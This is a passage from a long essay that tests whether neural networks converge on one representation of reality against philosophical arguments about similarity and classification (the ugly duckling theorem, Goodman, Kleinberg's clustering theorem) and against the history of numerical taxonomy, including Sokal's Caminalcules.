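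A realist can answer that more varied training data would remove the bias. If the data included satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, the peculiarities of holiday photos should matter less. The sceptic replies that people also designed the instruments that collect such data and chose where to point them. This is true, but people can still use instruments to correct their own picture of the world. For example, people cannot see the ultraviolet patterns on flowers, and learned about them from cameras that record ultraviolet light.

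Physics provides another reason for doubt, since its theories at different scales do not always fit together neatly. Ray theory predicts that the bright curve at the bottom of a sunlit cup is infinitely bright. Wave theory predicts a finite brightness and fine fringes, and physicists need special mathematics to connect the two. A network trained on data from every scale might end up with a patchwork of concepts instead of a single scheme. But this is a stronger argument against a single scheme than against convergence, because networks might all end up with much the same patchwork, as physicists around the world have.

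### The bee's world and ours

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops the sceptical case into a theory of when systems agree. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's includes ultraviolet but not red. On this hypothesis, a creature's representations depend on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's depend on its training data, design and training goal. Two systems agree where these constraints overlap, so researchers should expect clusters of partial agreement instead of one universal scheme.

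Bosch and colleagues think the networks tested so far agree because they share a "human-centric Umwelt", or perceptual world. The networks are trained on pictures of human surroundings, often using object categories that people have named, and their designs borrow from human vision. Researchers who find agreement between such networks and human brains may therefore have found one cluster of similar systems and mistaken it for the full range.

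The opposing view is that good networks resemble one another, while bad networks are each bad in their own way. It is called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. If it were right, differences should look like random error, but Bosch and colleagues point out that many are systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while humans have three. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. A network can also improve at its task without becoming more like a brain.

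The shrimp is weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues than it looks, because their more cautious version of the Platonic hypothesis limits agreement to the information that two systems both receive, and shrimps and humans receive different light. The two theories differ more clearly about systems that receive the same information but have different aims. In Bosch and colleagues' example, one network learns to tell dog breeds apart and another learns to find tumours. Each detects different features, and neither is a better model of the world. Huh and colleagues would expect the difference to shrink if one network had to do both jobs. Bosch and colleagues allow that a huge model might contain every Umwelt, but predict that it would need a way to select the part relevant to a given creature.

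The Umwelt hypothesis may explain too much, because after two systems agree, someone can nearly always find a constraint that they share. For example, light receptors evolved several times independently, and Bosch and colleagues attribute this to constraints that overlap at a deeper level. They also accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training networks on smells or echoes, with unfamiliar designs and goals, and checking whether agreement fades as the constraints move away from human ones.

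### Agreement about dragons

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts the measurements showing that networks share a structure, but rejects the claim that this structure is fundamental to reality. It takes no position on whether the structure is accurate. Its best example is the dragon. An English language model will place "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", a Portuguese one will do the same with its own words, and an image model will do the same with pictures. Their representations match very closely even though dragons don't exist.

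A realist can reply that stories and paintings are part of the world, and that the networks have described them correctly. That seems fair, but a realist who says this concedes that agreement between words and pictures can come from human culture, even when the animal they depict does not exist.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a related problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose part of a network responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light. Does it represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or does it represent "dog, or horse in bad light"? If a second network responded the same way, its similarity table would match the first's, but the match would not settle the question. Researchers would also need to know how the rest of each network uses the response.

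*Reality and Practice* (2026) applies similar caution to the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge on the PMI table, which records only how observations relate to one another. The table doesn't require an ideal reality behind those observations.

*Reality and Practice* offers an alternative based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. On this reading, categories are useful summaries of such similarities, and pictures and words go together because people use them together. Networks are converging on the way people use them at one moment in history. If so, a network trained only on text from the centuries when whales passed for fish should classify whales differently from one trained on current text. But *Reality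 and Practice* also says that physical constraints limit human practice, which leaves room for some realism, since calling a whale a fish doesn't enable it to breathe water.

### The same argument about people

Anthropologists had a similar dispute decades earlier. Brent Berlin, who studied how communities classify plants and animals, used to ask a student to sort a pile of Amazonian bird skins. The student's groups matched those recognised by ornithologists and by the Huambisa and Aguaruna people of Peru. Berlin concluded that all of them were responding to real gaps in nature. David Ludwig's *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification* calls this kind of reasoning convergence metaphysics.

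Ludwig describes how Berlin's allies undermined his argument. Berlin had drawn on cognitive psychology, where researchers were then looking for mental structures common to all people. In the 1980s the anthropologist Scott Atran pointed out that these structures alone could explain the agreement. Many cultures have a category for trees, but trees are not a single evolutionary branch, since an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. People may agree about trees because humans are all about the same height and have the same kind of eyes.

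Atran also questioned whether the scientists' classifications were independent evidence. The ornithologist and the student have the same sort of brain despite their different educations, and older scientific classifications relied heavily on what organisms look like. If folk categories match those classifications better than they match phylogeny, Atran argued, the match may show how much common sense still influences science.

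Ludwig accepts that some categories are more than inventions. Jaguars are distinct from other animals in their behaviour, ecology, anatomy, genes and ancestry, so people with different interests will still pick them out. This is a better argument than Berlin's, because these criteria often group organisms differently. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* gives examples from the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who have some mushroom categories that each match a single scientific group and another that combines chanterelles with hedgehog mushrooms. Neither a shared human mind nor natural gaps between groups of organisms can fully explain this mixed record.

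### Molecules as witnesses

If shared human interests explain the agreement between networks, that agreement should weaken when the data have little to do with everyday life. Realists can point to evidence that it doesn't. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, while others read the positions of its atoms in space.

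The two kinds of model agreed more closely about small molecules than language and vision models had with each other in earlier work. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the best one. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. The atoms were not chosen for their visual appeal, as the subjects of photographs often are.

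But the data are not very independent. A string of symbols lists a molecule's atoms and bonds, and the small molecules in the test vary little in shape once those are fixed. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the string and the coordinates therefore carry much the same information. The agreement is real, but it reflects this overlap in the data.

Of the 34 models in the study that read atomic positions, 30 learned from one or more of the same three collections of materials. Researchers calculated the energies in those collections with density functional theory, an approximate way to work out how electrons behave, rather than measuring them in a laboratory. They used the same version of the approximation, known as PBE, with somewhat different settings. Any systematic error in PBE would pass to all 30 models, much as sample preparation produced the mesosomes seen under every microscope.

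Edamadaka and colleagues found clear signs of this inheritance. They drew what they call an evolutionary tree of the models, though it shows similarity rather than descent, which makes it a phenogram in Sokal's terms. The tree groups models first by training data and only then by design. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than two with the same design but different data.

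The result for unfamiliar inputs is worse for the realist. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training, almost all the models did badly, yet their representations became more alike overall and now clustered by model design. The models agreed here because they had all lost the same important chemical information.

One family of models, MACE-OFF, comes closer to being an independent test. It was trained on a different collection of molecules, with energies calculated using a different approximation. It predicts the energies of small molecules well, but its representations have little in common with those of the other leading models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it has learned a solution that works only locally, and one of its rivals does perform better on a broader test. A sceptic would say that the most independent models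 differ from the rest because agreement comes from shared data and methods. Evidence from one family of models isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

Proteins give realists better evidence. Models that read a protein's sequence of amino acids agree with models that read its folded shape nearly twice as closely as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. Biologists determine sequences and shapes by different laboratory methods, so an error in one is less likely to appear in the other. The sequence also largely determines the shape, so the agreement could come from the proteins themselves rather than from laboratory methods. However, several of the models were trained on both sequences and shapes, so the two kinds of model are not fully independent.

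## The case that many classifications are correct

When a model that processes protein sequences agrees with one that processes protein shapes, realists and sceptics argue about why. Pluralists first ask what it means for two proteins, or two animals, to be alike. They hold that things have no degree of similarity until someone decides which properties count and how much each one matters. If different purposes justify different decisions, several classifications of the same things can be correct.

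### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, an ugly duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

An example with four animals shows why. Someone with no opinion about which groupings of a shark, a salmon, a dolphin and a cow make sense has to consider every possible grouping. Each animal is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes, including the empty one. For each of two very different pairs, these are the classes that contain both animals.

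| Other animals in the class | Classes with shark and salmon | Classes with shark and cow |
|---|---|---|
| None | shark, salmon | shark, cow |
| One | shark, salmon, dolphin | shark, cow, dolphin |
| One | shark, salmon, cow | shark, cow, salmon |
| Two | all four | all four |

Both pairs share four classes, and so does every other pair. Once the two animals are in, each of the other two can be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. With *n* distinct objects there are *n* − 2 others, so the number of classes that any pair shares is

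$$\underbrace{2\times 2\times\cdots\times 2}_{n-2\ \text{times}}=2^{\,n-2}$$

Counting shared absences doesn't make some pairs more similar than others, because another $2^{n-2}$ classes leave out both members of any pair. Any two of the four animals therefore match on 8 of the 16 classes, a similarity of one half.

Sharks and cows have a property in common, since each either lives in water or has a bony skeleton, but not both. Salmon and dolphins lack this property, which we can call Q, because they live in water and have bony skeletons. A zoologist could object that Q is an artificial compound of two real properties. But someone who had grown up with Q as a basic word could say the same about having a bony skeleton, since an animal has one exactly when it either lives in water or has Q, but not both. Whether a property is simple or compound therefore depends on which words a language treats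 as basic.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped the ugly duckling theorem with the problem of "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Roughly, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. We can't choose between the words by logic alone.

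This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a long enough list of characters will produce an objective classification by itself. Sokal and Sneath expected similarities to stabilize as the list grew. If the list grew to include every possible class, they would stabilize at the same value, one half, for every pair. Sokal and Sneath avoided this only because they gave equal weight to inherited characters rather than to everything one could say about an animal.

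### Goodman's luggage

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, gave the same count of shared classes and called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties fails because every pair has the same number. Counting only the important ones would avoid this, but Goodman thought importance changes with every shift of context and interest.

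His example is the luggage at an airport check-in desk. An onlooker may group the bags by shape, colour or make, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and owner. There is no further fact about which bags are really most alike. Once someone states how two bags are similar, for example that both are going to Lisbon, calling them similar adds nothing.

Another of Goodman's cases applies to clustering. It involves three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two have a colour in common, but no colour is common to all three. A program that works only from the similarities between pairs could put the discs in one group even though no feature is common to them all.

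Psychologists have not given up on similarity. Amos Tversky proposed that people compare two things by listing features of each, adding up what they share and subtracting what they don't:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two lists, *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and the Greek letters set the weight of shared features and of those that only one thing has. *Similarity After Goodman* (Decock and Douven, 2011) uses this model and a geometrical one to argue that Goodman had real insights but was wrong to dismiss similarity altogether. *Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, also recommends Tversky's model, but points out that the answer reflects only what the user put into the lists and weights.

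A related reply is that people never compare whole objects, only partial mental pictures of them with a limited number of features. According to *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013), this removes the philosophical worry. That is true for any one person or program with a fixed set of features. But the worry still applies when two of them use different features and disagree, which is the case that matters for convergence.

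### No perfect rule for clustering

Suppose that everyone did agree on the distances between the animals. They would still need a rule for turning distances into groups, and in 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no rule can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when switching from inches to centimetres, leaves the groups unchanged.
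- Richness: the rule can produce any possible grouping, given suitable distances.
- Consistency: moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, leaves the groups unchanged.

No rule can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, some set of distances *D* makes the rule put all the animals into one group, and another set *E* makes it leave every animal by itself. If we shrink all the distances in *E* by the same factor until each is smaller than every distance in *D*, the animals stay separate by scale invariance. If we then stretch each distance to its value in *D*, we only move apart animals that are in different groups, so by consistency they still stay separate. But the distances now equal *D*, for which the rule puts all the animals into one group, which is a contradiction.

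For any two of the conditions, there is a rule that meets both. A taxonomist can join the nearest animals first and stop at a fixed number of groups, which violates richness, or stop at a fixed distance, which violates scale invariance. Stopping at a fixed distance is close to what pheneticists did when they cut a phenogram at a chosen level of similarity. They chose the level by habit. *Similarity* reports that bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or even 99%.

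Consistency is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. Suppose a rule puts six beetles into one group, and someone then moves them into two tight trios that are barely closer to each other than before. Most people would now see two groups, but consistency requires the rule to keep one. *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* (Watson, 2023) cites later work that tries to avoid the theorem's conclusion by changing the conditions. Kleinberg's result doesn't make clustering hopeless, but it does mean that anyone who chooses a rule also chooses which reasonable-sounding condition to give up.

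### Right for a purpose

The philosopher John Dupré combined these choices with a belief in a real world, and called his view promiscuous realism. As Gnoli describes it, there are real boundaries between things, but many ways of drawing them, depending on our interests, and none is more correct than the rest. The philosopher Ian Hacking also rejected the idea of a single best taxonomy that represents nature as it is.

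The periodic table arranges the elements by properties that interest chemists. Gnoli mentions an alternative, the Stowe table, which arranges them by quantum numbers and suits physicists better. This is a mild pluralism, because both tables contain the same elements. Dupré needs cases in which the groups themselves differ, such as the tomato, which botanists class as a fruit and cooks as a vegetable. Gnoli hopes a library can give each concept one permanent place, which someone still has to choose, and combine it with others as readers need, so that the concept of rice is the same in books about botany and books about trade.

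In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Hennig makes the pluralist case. Papers that introduce a new clustering method often claim that it finds the true groups, but most never define what those are. Hennig thinks there is no general definition, because people cluster things for different reasons. Someone who wants to show users one picture for each group in an image database needs every picture to be close to its group's representative. A biologist looking for species doesn't need that closeness, since members of a species may vary a great deal.

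These aims can conflict in very simple data, such as a ball of points with a wide ring of points around it. The ring is a good group if its members should be connected, but a poor one if they should be alike, because points on opposite sides of it are the farthest apart in the data. Authors like to use such data to show that k-means, a popular method that builds groups around average points, "fails" to recover the ball and the ring. That judgment assumes that a group's members should be connected. Similarly, a sociologist who groups people by ownership of factories, as Marx did, will find different social classes from one who groups them by education, because the choice of variable largely determines which classes there are to find.

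Hennig accepts that some distinctions seem impossible to escape, and he borrows from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever is not subject to our will. He asks researchers to say openly which kind of group they want, so that others can judge whether they have found it. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, goes further and argues that philosophers should study every kind together with the human aims behind it, including ethical and environmental ones.

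### Who finds the kinds?

In 2023 *Philosophy & Technology* published an exchange about whether clustering programs can find natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect real divisions in the world and not only our interests. David Watson had proposed that people learn to identify such kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". He was not a strict realist, because he thought different groupings of the same things could each be the right answer to a different question. For example, a program that sorts photographs of pets into two groups may separate cats from dogs, and one that sorts them into four may separate breeds.

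Tom Sterkenburg objected that the program contributes little to finding natural kinds. People have to choose the data and a measure of distance before it runs, then test whether the resulting groups support predictions, so they may deserve the credit for any natural kinds that emerge. Sterkenburg also cited Kleinberg's theorem as a sign that clustering has no agreed standard of success, and so no theoretical guarantee that its groups are natural.

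Watson replied that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm. Engineers who train a network on labelled examples also choose which error it should minimise, and people still accept that the network has learned something. By his standards, good clusters should be stable and extend to new data. He maintained that clustering, or something very much like it, is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds". According to the blog post *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, the dispute had narrowed by this last round to whether some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. The post suggests an even more modest version, in which algorithms construct clusters and people decide whether the clusters are kinds.

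In *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Mollema (2024) criticises Sterkenburg for asking for a mathematical guarantee, since a method without one can still help scientists approximate real kinds. Mollema also argues that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental process would make his claim true. Finally, Mollema doubts that everyday thought finds natural kinds at all. People call many liquids "water" even though they contain a good deal besides H₂O, so Watson can say at most that we identify kinds by clustering, not that those kinds are natural.

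In cancer research, scientists cluster tumours and then check whether patients' survival times differ between the groups. Sterkenburg is right that the clustering program doesn't perform this check. But if survival does differ, the groups predict something that nobody used to form them. That is the realist's best kind of evidence, and it counts however much the researchers contributed. The exchange leaves open whether two teams working separately would have chosen the same measurements and distance metric.

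### Letting theory choose

Biologists had an answer to Goodman well before that exchange. Both the cladists and Mayr's school of evolutionary taxonomy held that taxonomists need a theory to decide which similarities count, and that evolution provides one. Cladists count only new features that the members of a group inherited from a shared ancestor. Milk is evidence for grouping dolphins with cows. The cold blood of sharks and salmon is not evidence for grouping them, because it goes back to much older ancestors. The streamlined bodies of dolphins and sharks are not evidence either, because they evolved separately. In Watanabe's terms, cladists give most of the possible classes a weight of zero.

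A classification that aims to recover descent has one right answer, because lineages split in a particular order. If two cladists draw different trees of the same animals, at least one tree is wrong. Goodman's essay is compatible with this. He argued that scientists can't tell whether they have repeated an experiment until they have at least a partial theory of what matters in it, which implies that with a theory they can.

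The pluralist can accept all this and point out that descent is only one aim of classification. Mayr's school believed in evolution, as the cladists did, but it wanted to record more than descent, so it kept groups that the cladists broke up. Even classifying bacteria by descent doesn't always give a single tree, because bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours and different genes can have different histories.

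A better argument for classifying by descent is that it is useful even to people who have no interest in descent. Davis (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, asks why someone who isn't a biologist shouldn't class dolphins with fish, as "finned swimmy animals". Davis answers that this category does badly on what amounts to Gilmour's test, because someone who knows that an animal belongs to it can infer little beyond the definition. Someone who knows that an animal is a dolphin can also predict that it has eyelids, sleeps with half its brain at a time, and has a particular number of bones. We can be confident that nearly all dolphins of one species have the same number of bones without having counted them.

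Davis explains this by the place of genes in the chain of causes. A dolphin's DNA causes both its blowhole and its flippers, so once an observer knows the animal is a dolphin, seeing the blowhole gives no new information about the flippers. This is the mediation condition for a natural latent, and Davis credits Wentworth with explaining its importance. Living in water also causes similarities, but fewer. Davis illustrates the difference with lists of ten numbers. If one list matches a second in three positions and a third in the other seven, a rich language will have words for both pairings, but people will find the pairing with seven matches more useful.

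Goodman would ask who chose the ten positions. The reply has to be that they stand for things people go on to discover, such as bones and eyelids, rather than artificial compounds like Q. That is plausible for animals, but it assumes we already have some sense of which discoveries are worth counting.

Readers of Davis's post raised other objections. One pointed out that ancestry explains why dolphins breathe air, but that explaining why dolphins and fish bend their bodies in similar ways to swim requires knowing how water moves. Another asked whether whales would still belong with mammals if, after another billion years in the sea, they were like fish in 99% of ways. Davis said no, because categories should give useful information, and added that the argument had never been that ancestry must always determine the category. Davis also doesn't insist on cladistic groups, and accepts "fish"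 as a sensible word even though it leaves out the land animals that descended from fish.

Many classifications are legitimate, but some rank higher because they support more predictions in more situations, and people with different interests will keep returning to those. Franklin-Hall (2015) defends a similar position in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, where natural kinds are the categories that would serve us and a wide range of other possible agents. On this view, natural kinds depend on the needs of agents in general, but not much on the needs of any one agent. Like the natural abstraction hypothesis, this view suggests that minds with different aims will converge to some extent.

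The philosopher Tim Lewens has defended a modest form of phenetics, the classification of organisms by overall similarity, as one approach among several. Philosophers have criticised phenetics almost universally for thirty years, but Lewens points out that microbiologists and botanists still practise it. He also argues that the idea of overall similarity is defensible, and that even W. V. Quine, whom critics of similarity often cite in support, implicitly relied on it. He defends phenetics only for certain parts of biology, and gives up the pheneticists' hope of one method for every organism.

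### A learner that already has weights

The ugly duckling theorem poses no direct problem for neural networks, because no network treats all classes equally. A network's design makes some functions easier to learn than others, and training favors distinctions that reduce its errors. Its similarities therefore result from learning to predict. Goodman similarly thought that our habits of prediction might explain which things we find similar, rather than the reverse.

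A preference for simple descriptions is one source of weights. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats each class as the output of a computer program and gives a program *p* of length |*p*| the weight

$$e^{-\beta |p|}$$

where β is a number that sets how strongly short programs count. When β is very large, only the shortest descriptions matter. As β falls to zero, long and short programs count alike and the ugly duckling returns. At β = ln 2, each extra unit of length halves a program's weight.

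Under a rough version of this halving, the shark is more similar to the salmon than to the cow. A class has a weight of 1/2 if one ordinary character is enough to pick it out from among the four animals, and 1/4 if that takes two. The totals exclude the class of all four animals, which every pair shares. Shark and salmon share a class for cold blood (1/2), a class for living in water (1/2), and the class of everything but the dolphin (1/4), for a total of 1.25. Shark and cow also share three classes, but each takes two characters to pick out, so their total is 0.75.

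The result still depends on the vocabulary. If Q replaces "bony skeleton" as a basic word, a single word picks out the class of shark and cow, and their total rises to 1. The salmon is still closer, but by half as much. Such differences can decide the outcome for short descriptions, but they matter less for long ones, because a program of fixed length can translate one vocabulary into another.

So the theorem doesn't prevent any one network from having sensible categories, but whether different networks weight features the same way remains an open question. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks is, in effect, that a broad enough training goal leaves networks little freedom to differ. But even a very broad goal gives some features more weight than others. A network that learns to predict text is scored on every word by the same formula, so commas, being so common, together shape it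 far more than the rare word that tells a reader whether a mushroom is poisonous, even though that word matters more to a forager.

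## Whether different measurements and formulas gave the same groups

Classifiers that weight features differently may still produce the same groups, if the groups are distinct enough. Numerical taxonomists could test this because they knew which characters and which formula had produced each tree. Sokal and Sneath had predicted that similarities would stabilize as a taxonomist added characters, and that it would hardly matter which part of the animal the characters came from. From the early 1960s to the early 1980s, Sokal and other biologists varied the characters, the people who recorded them and the formula, and compared the results.

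### Animals with a known family tree

Nobody knows the phylogeny of real organisms for certain, which limits tests on them. Joseph Camin, the Kansas colleague with whom Sokal had published an early method for estimating trees, drew a set of imaginary animals with a known phylogeny, the Caminalcules, on stencils for an office duplicating machine. Sokal (1983), in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*, explains that Camin made new species by tracing earlier ones and changing only the features he wanted to, so each species inherited the rest. The group has 29 living species and 48 fossil species, which evolved over 19 periods.

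Camin originally intended the animals for a study of how taxonomists make judgements. He never made his rules explicit or kept a written record of the changes. He gave Sokal the true tree in 1970, but Sokal did not study it closely until 1981, so it probably had little influence on the earlier groupings.

Sokal compared the Caminalcules, which are invented animals, with 19 sets of data on real ones. One measure divides the amount of change in an estimated tree by the least that the characters could require. A value of 1 would mean that no feature evolved twice or changed back. The Caminalcules scored 1.4, and the real animals ranged from 1.2 to 6.7, with the highest score going to the bees that Michener and Sokal had classified in 1957. The Caminalcules are therefore within the natural range, but their characters conflict much less than those of the bees, so a method that does well on them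 might do worse on real insects.

### Doing without the expert

In 1967 Rohlf and Sokal used the living Caminalcules to test how much the choice of characters mattered. They laid 25 IBM punch cards, each with 25 randomly placed holes, over the drawings and recorded whether black ink showed through at each of the 625 holes. The resulting groupings agreed well with those from 86 characters that A. J. Boyce and I. Huber had chosen deliberately.

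This result strongly supports Sokal and Sneath. If random holes can replace an expert's list, the groups must be present in the drawings and not only in the expert's training. The cards also resemble a vision network's input, since a digital photograph is a grid of brightness values recorded without regard to what the picture shows.

But the drawings were well suited to the cards. Camin traced his animals from one another, so a hole over one animal's arm would often fall on the same part of its relatives. Real beetles in different poses would not line up so neatly. The cards and the chosen characters also described the same drawings, so the experiment only varied how people sampled the evidence.

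The placement of two odd species, numbers 3 and 4, also differed. They have rudimentary hind appendages and a body so long that the neck has disappeared. In one of the trees that Rohlf and Sokal made by mechanical scanning, they form a genus as distinct as any other, but in the tree from Boyce and Huber's characters they join a neighbouring genus. This is probably because scanning in effect weights a feature by the area it covers. A long body changes what shows through many holes, but may account for only one or two entries in a list of characters.

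In a 1970 study, Sokal and Rohlf replaced the expert with an "intelligent ignoramus", their term for someone who can observe carefully but knows no taxonomy. Two technicians without taxonomic training each described 25 species of bees. The similarities between species calculated from either technician's data agreed only moderately with those from the experts' data, but those from the technicians' pooled data agreed much better.

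Pooling could have helped by giving a longer list of characters, though doubling a list of independent characters reduces the error due to chance by only about 30%. It also allowed one technician's habits to offset the other's, which more work by the same person would not have done. A second observer may therefore be worth more than a second list from the same observer.

The descriptions differed in detail. Between 18% and 40% of the characters were unique to one list, and the genera came out less distinct than in the experts' data. An expert who already knows the genera may notice the characters that separate them, which sharpens the groups. The study had no independent check on whether the genera were right, so it could not establish whether this would be skill or circular reasoning.

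### Size or shape

Changing the formula did more damage than changing the observer. Sokal and his colleagues mainly used two coefficients. The taxonomic distance *d* measures how far apart two animals' values are, while the correlation *r* measures whether their values rise and fall together from one character to the next:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}\qquad r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

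Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two animals' values for character *i*, *n* is the number of characters, and the bars denote each animal's average. Three invented animals, measured in centimetres, show how the coefficients can give different results.

| Animal | Head | Trunk | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runner | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Large runner | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Small burrower | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The large runner has the same proportions as the small one but is twice the size, so their correlation is 1, the highest possible. The small runner and the burrower have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. But the distance between the two runners is 4.3, and the distance from the small runner to the burrower is only 2.4. Correlation therefore pairs the two runners, while distance pairs the two small animals. Taxonomists usually put all the characters on a common scale first, but that would not change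 the pairings here.

One formula mostly measures similarity in shape, and the other partly measures similarity in size. Neither is wrong, since "overall similarity" could mean either. Sokal reports that the two coefficients gave substantially different trees for the Caminalcules, even with the same characters and clustering rule. The trees differed in their genera as well as in which species they grouped together.

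Sokal needed one of these trees as a standard and chose the one from correlations, mainly because it was closer to the groups that taxonomists, who tend to go by shape, made by eye. This tree also reproduced the similarities behind it more faithfully than any earlier one. The choice was sensible, but it brought back the expert judgement that numerical taxonomy was meant to replace. Once human groupings have helped to select a formula, a match between its tree and human groupings is not independent evidence for either.

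The standard tree has five genera, and each corresponds to a branch of Camin's true tree. But the branches began at very different times, so animals in one genus may share a much older common ancestor than animals in another.

Smaller changes to the data had smaller effects. Sokal rechecked Boyce and Huber's table and found that 13 of its 2,494 entries seemed to be wrong and that one character never varied. Corrections, new measurements and new coding altered 33 of the remaining 85 characters. The similarities hardly changed, and the correlation between old and new values was 0.98 for one coefficient and 0.97 for the other.

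The trees changed rather more. A tree of 29 species that always splits in two has 27 groups, not counting single species and the whole set. An index of agreement divides the number of groups two trees share by this maximum. The correlation trees from before and after the revision shared 24 of the 27 groups, an index of 0.889, and the distance trees shared 22, an index of 0.815. All the changes were at the level of species, and the genera stayed the same.

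Sokal and Sneath's prediction was about the similarities, and a tree can be less stable than the similarities it is built from. Clustering must join one pair first even when two candidates are nearly tied, so a slight correction to the similarities can group a species with a different neighbour.

### One mosquito, two bodies

Insects that change form as they grow allowed a stricter test. A mosquito larva swims and the adult flies, but both have the same genes. If Sokal and Sneath were right that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character, a classification of larvae should match a classification of adults. Rohlf (1963), in *Congruence of larval and adult classifications in Aedes*, compared the two for a large genus of mosquitoes and found that they agreed only in part. Michener and Sokal tested the same hypothesis twice on bees in 1966, and different sets of characters again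 gave partly different classifications.

Partial agreement gives the hypothesis some support, since unrelated sets of genes would have produced no agreement beyond what comes from shared ancestry. But Sokal and Sneath had promised a single classification, and long lists of larval and adult characters were producing two different ones.

*Taxonomic Congruence* (Crisci, 1984) reviews the problem for biology as a whole. Congruence is the degree to which classifications of the same organisms contain the same groups. In theory, biologists who followed the right steps should have found perfect congruence, but they rarely did. Crisci attributes this partly to technique and partly to the organisms themselves. In mosaic evolution, for example, different parts of an organism change at different rates. If the larvae of two mosquito species stay in similar pools while the adults take to different hosts,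 the larvae may remain almost identical as the adults diverge. A taxonomist who measures both correctly will then get one classification from the larvae and another from the adults.

### Whose trees were steadier?

By the late 1970s cladists were using congruence to argue against phenetic methods. Mickevich (1978), in *Taxonomic congruence*, argued that cladistic methods gave more stable classifications than phenetic ones when the characters changed. The study applied eight methods to nine data sets, according to a reanalysis by Rohlf, Colless and Hart (1983), also titled *Taxonomic Congruence*. Mickevich compared trees from different classes of characters, such as larval and adult ones, or anatomy and proteins separated with an electric current.

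This result was awkward for the pheneticists, because they had promoted their methods as stable. Rohlf and Sokal objected to the study's design and methods in 1980. Mickevich replied the same year with a paper whose title referred to "Rohlf and Sokal's misunderstanding", but also modified some of the methods and presented new results. Also in 1980, the entomologists Schuh and Polhemus used anatomy, ecology and geography to compare the methods on a group of shore-dwelling bugs, and reported an advantage for cladistics. Sokal and Rohlf re-examined those data in 1981 and could not confirm the advantage.

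People could disagree about how well the same trees matched partly because agreement between trees needs a formula too. For example, one tree might join beetles *a* and *b*, then add *c*, *d* and *e* in turn, while another joins *b* and *c*, then adds *d*, *e* and finally *a*. The groups in the first tree (*ab*, *abc* and *abcd*) are all different from those in the second (*bc*, *bcd* and *bcde*), so the trees score zero on the index that Sokal used for the Caminalcules. But the trees would be identical without *a*, so they would be close on a measure that counted displaced beetles.

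Both sides were also defending schools of thought. Sokal complained that all the rival phylogenies were only estimates, since nobody knew the true history of any real group. That was one reason for publishing the Caminalcules, whose history was known, in full. Researchers can use a known history to test which tree is closer to the true descent, but not to decide whether a classification should reflect descent.

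A more basic problem is that congruence is a doubtful test for phenetics, though a good one for cladistics. Crisci points out that all the characters of a group of organisms share one branching history but need not share one pattern of similarity. So if a cladist gets different trees from larvae and adults, at least one tree has the branching wrong. When a pheneticist's trees differ, both may be accurate, because the organisms can resemble each other in one way as larvae and in another as adults.

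This defence keeps the pheneticists' trees but gives up their original promise. If larvae and adults have separate resemblances and both are real, there is no single true figure for similarity that the lists could approach.

### What more characters can settle

A narrower form of the matches asymptote hypothesis still held. Similarities become stable as a taxonomist adds characters of one kind and compares them with one formula, but they may approach different values with another kind of character or another formula.

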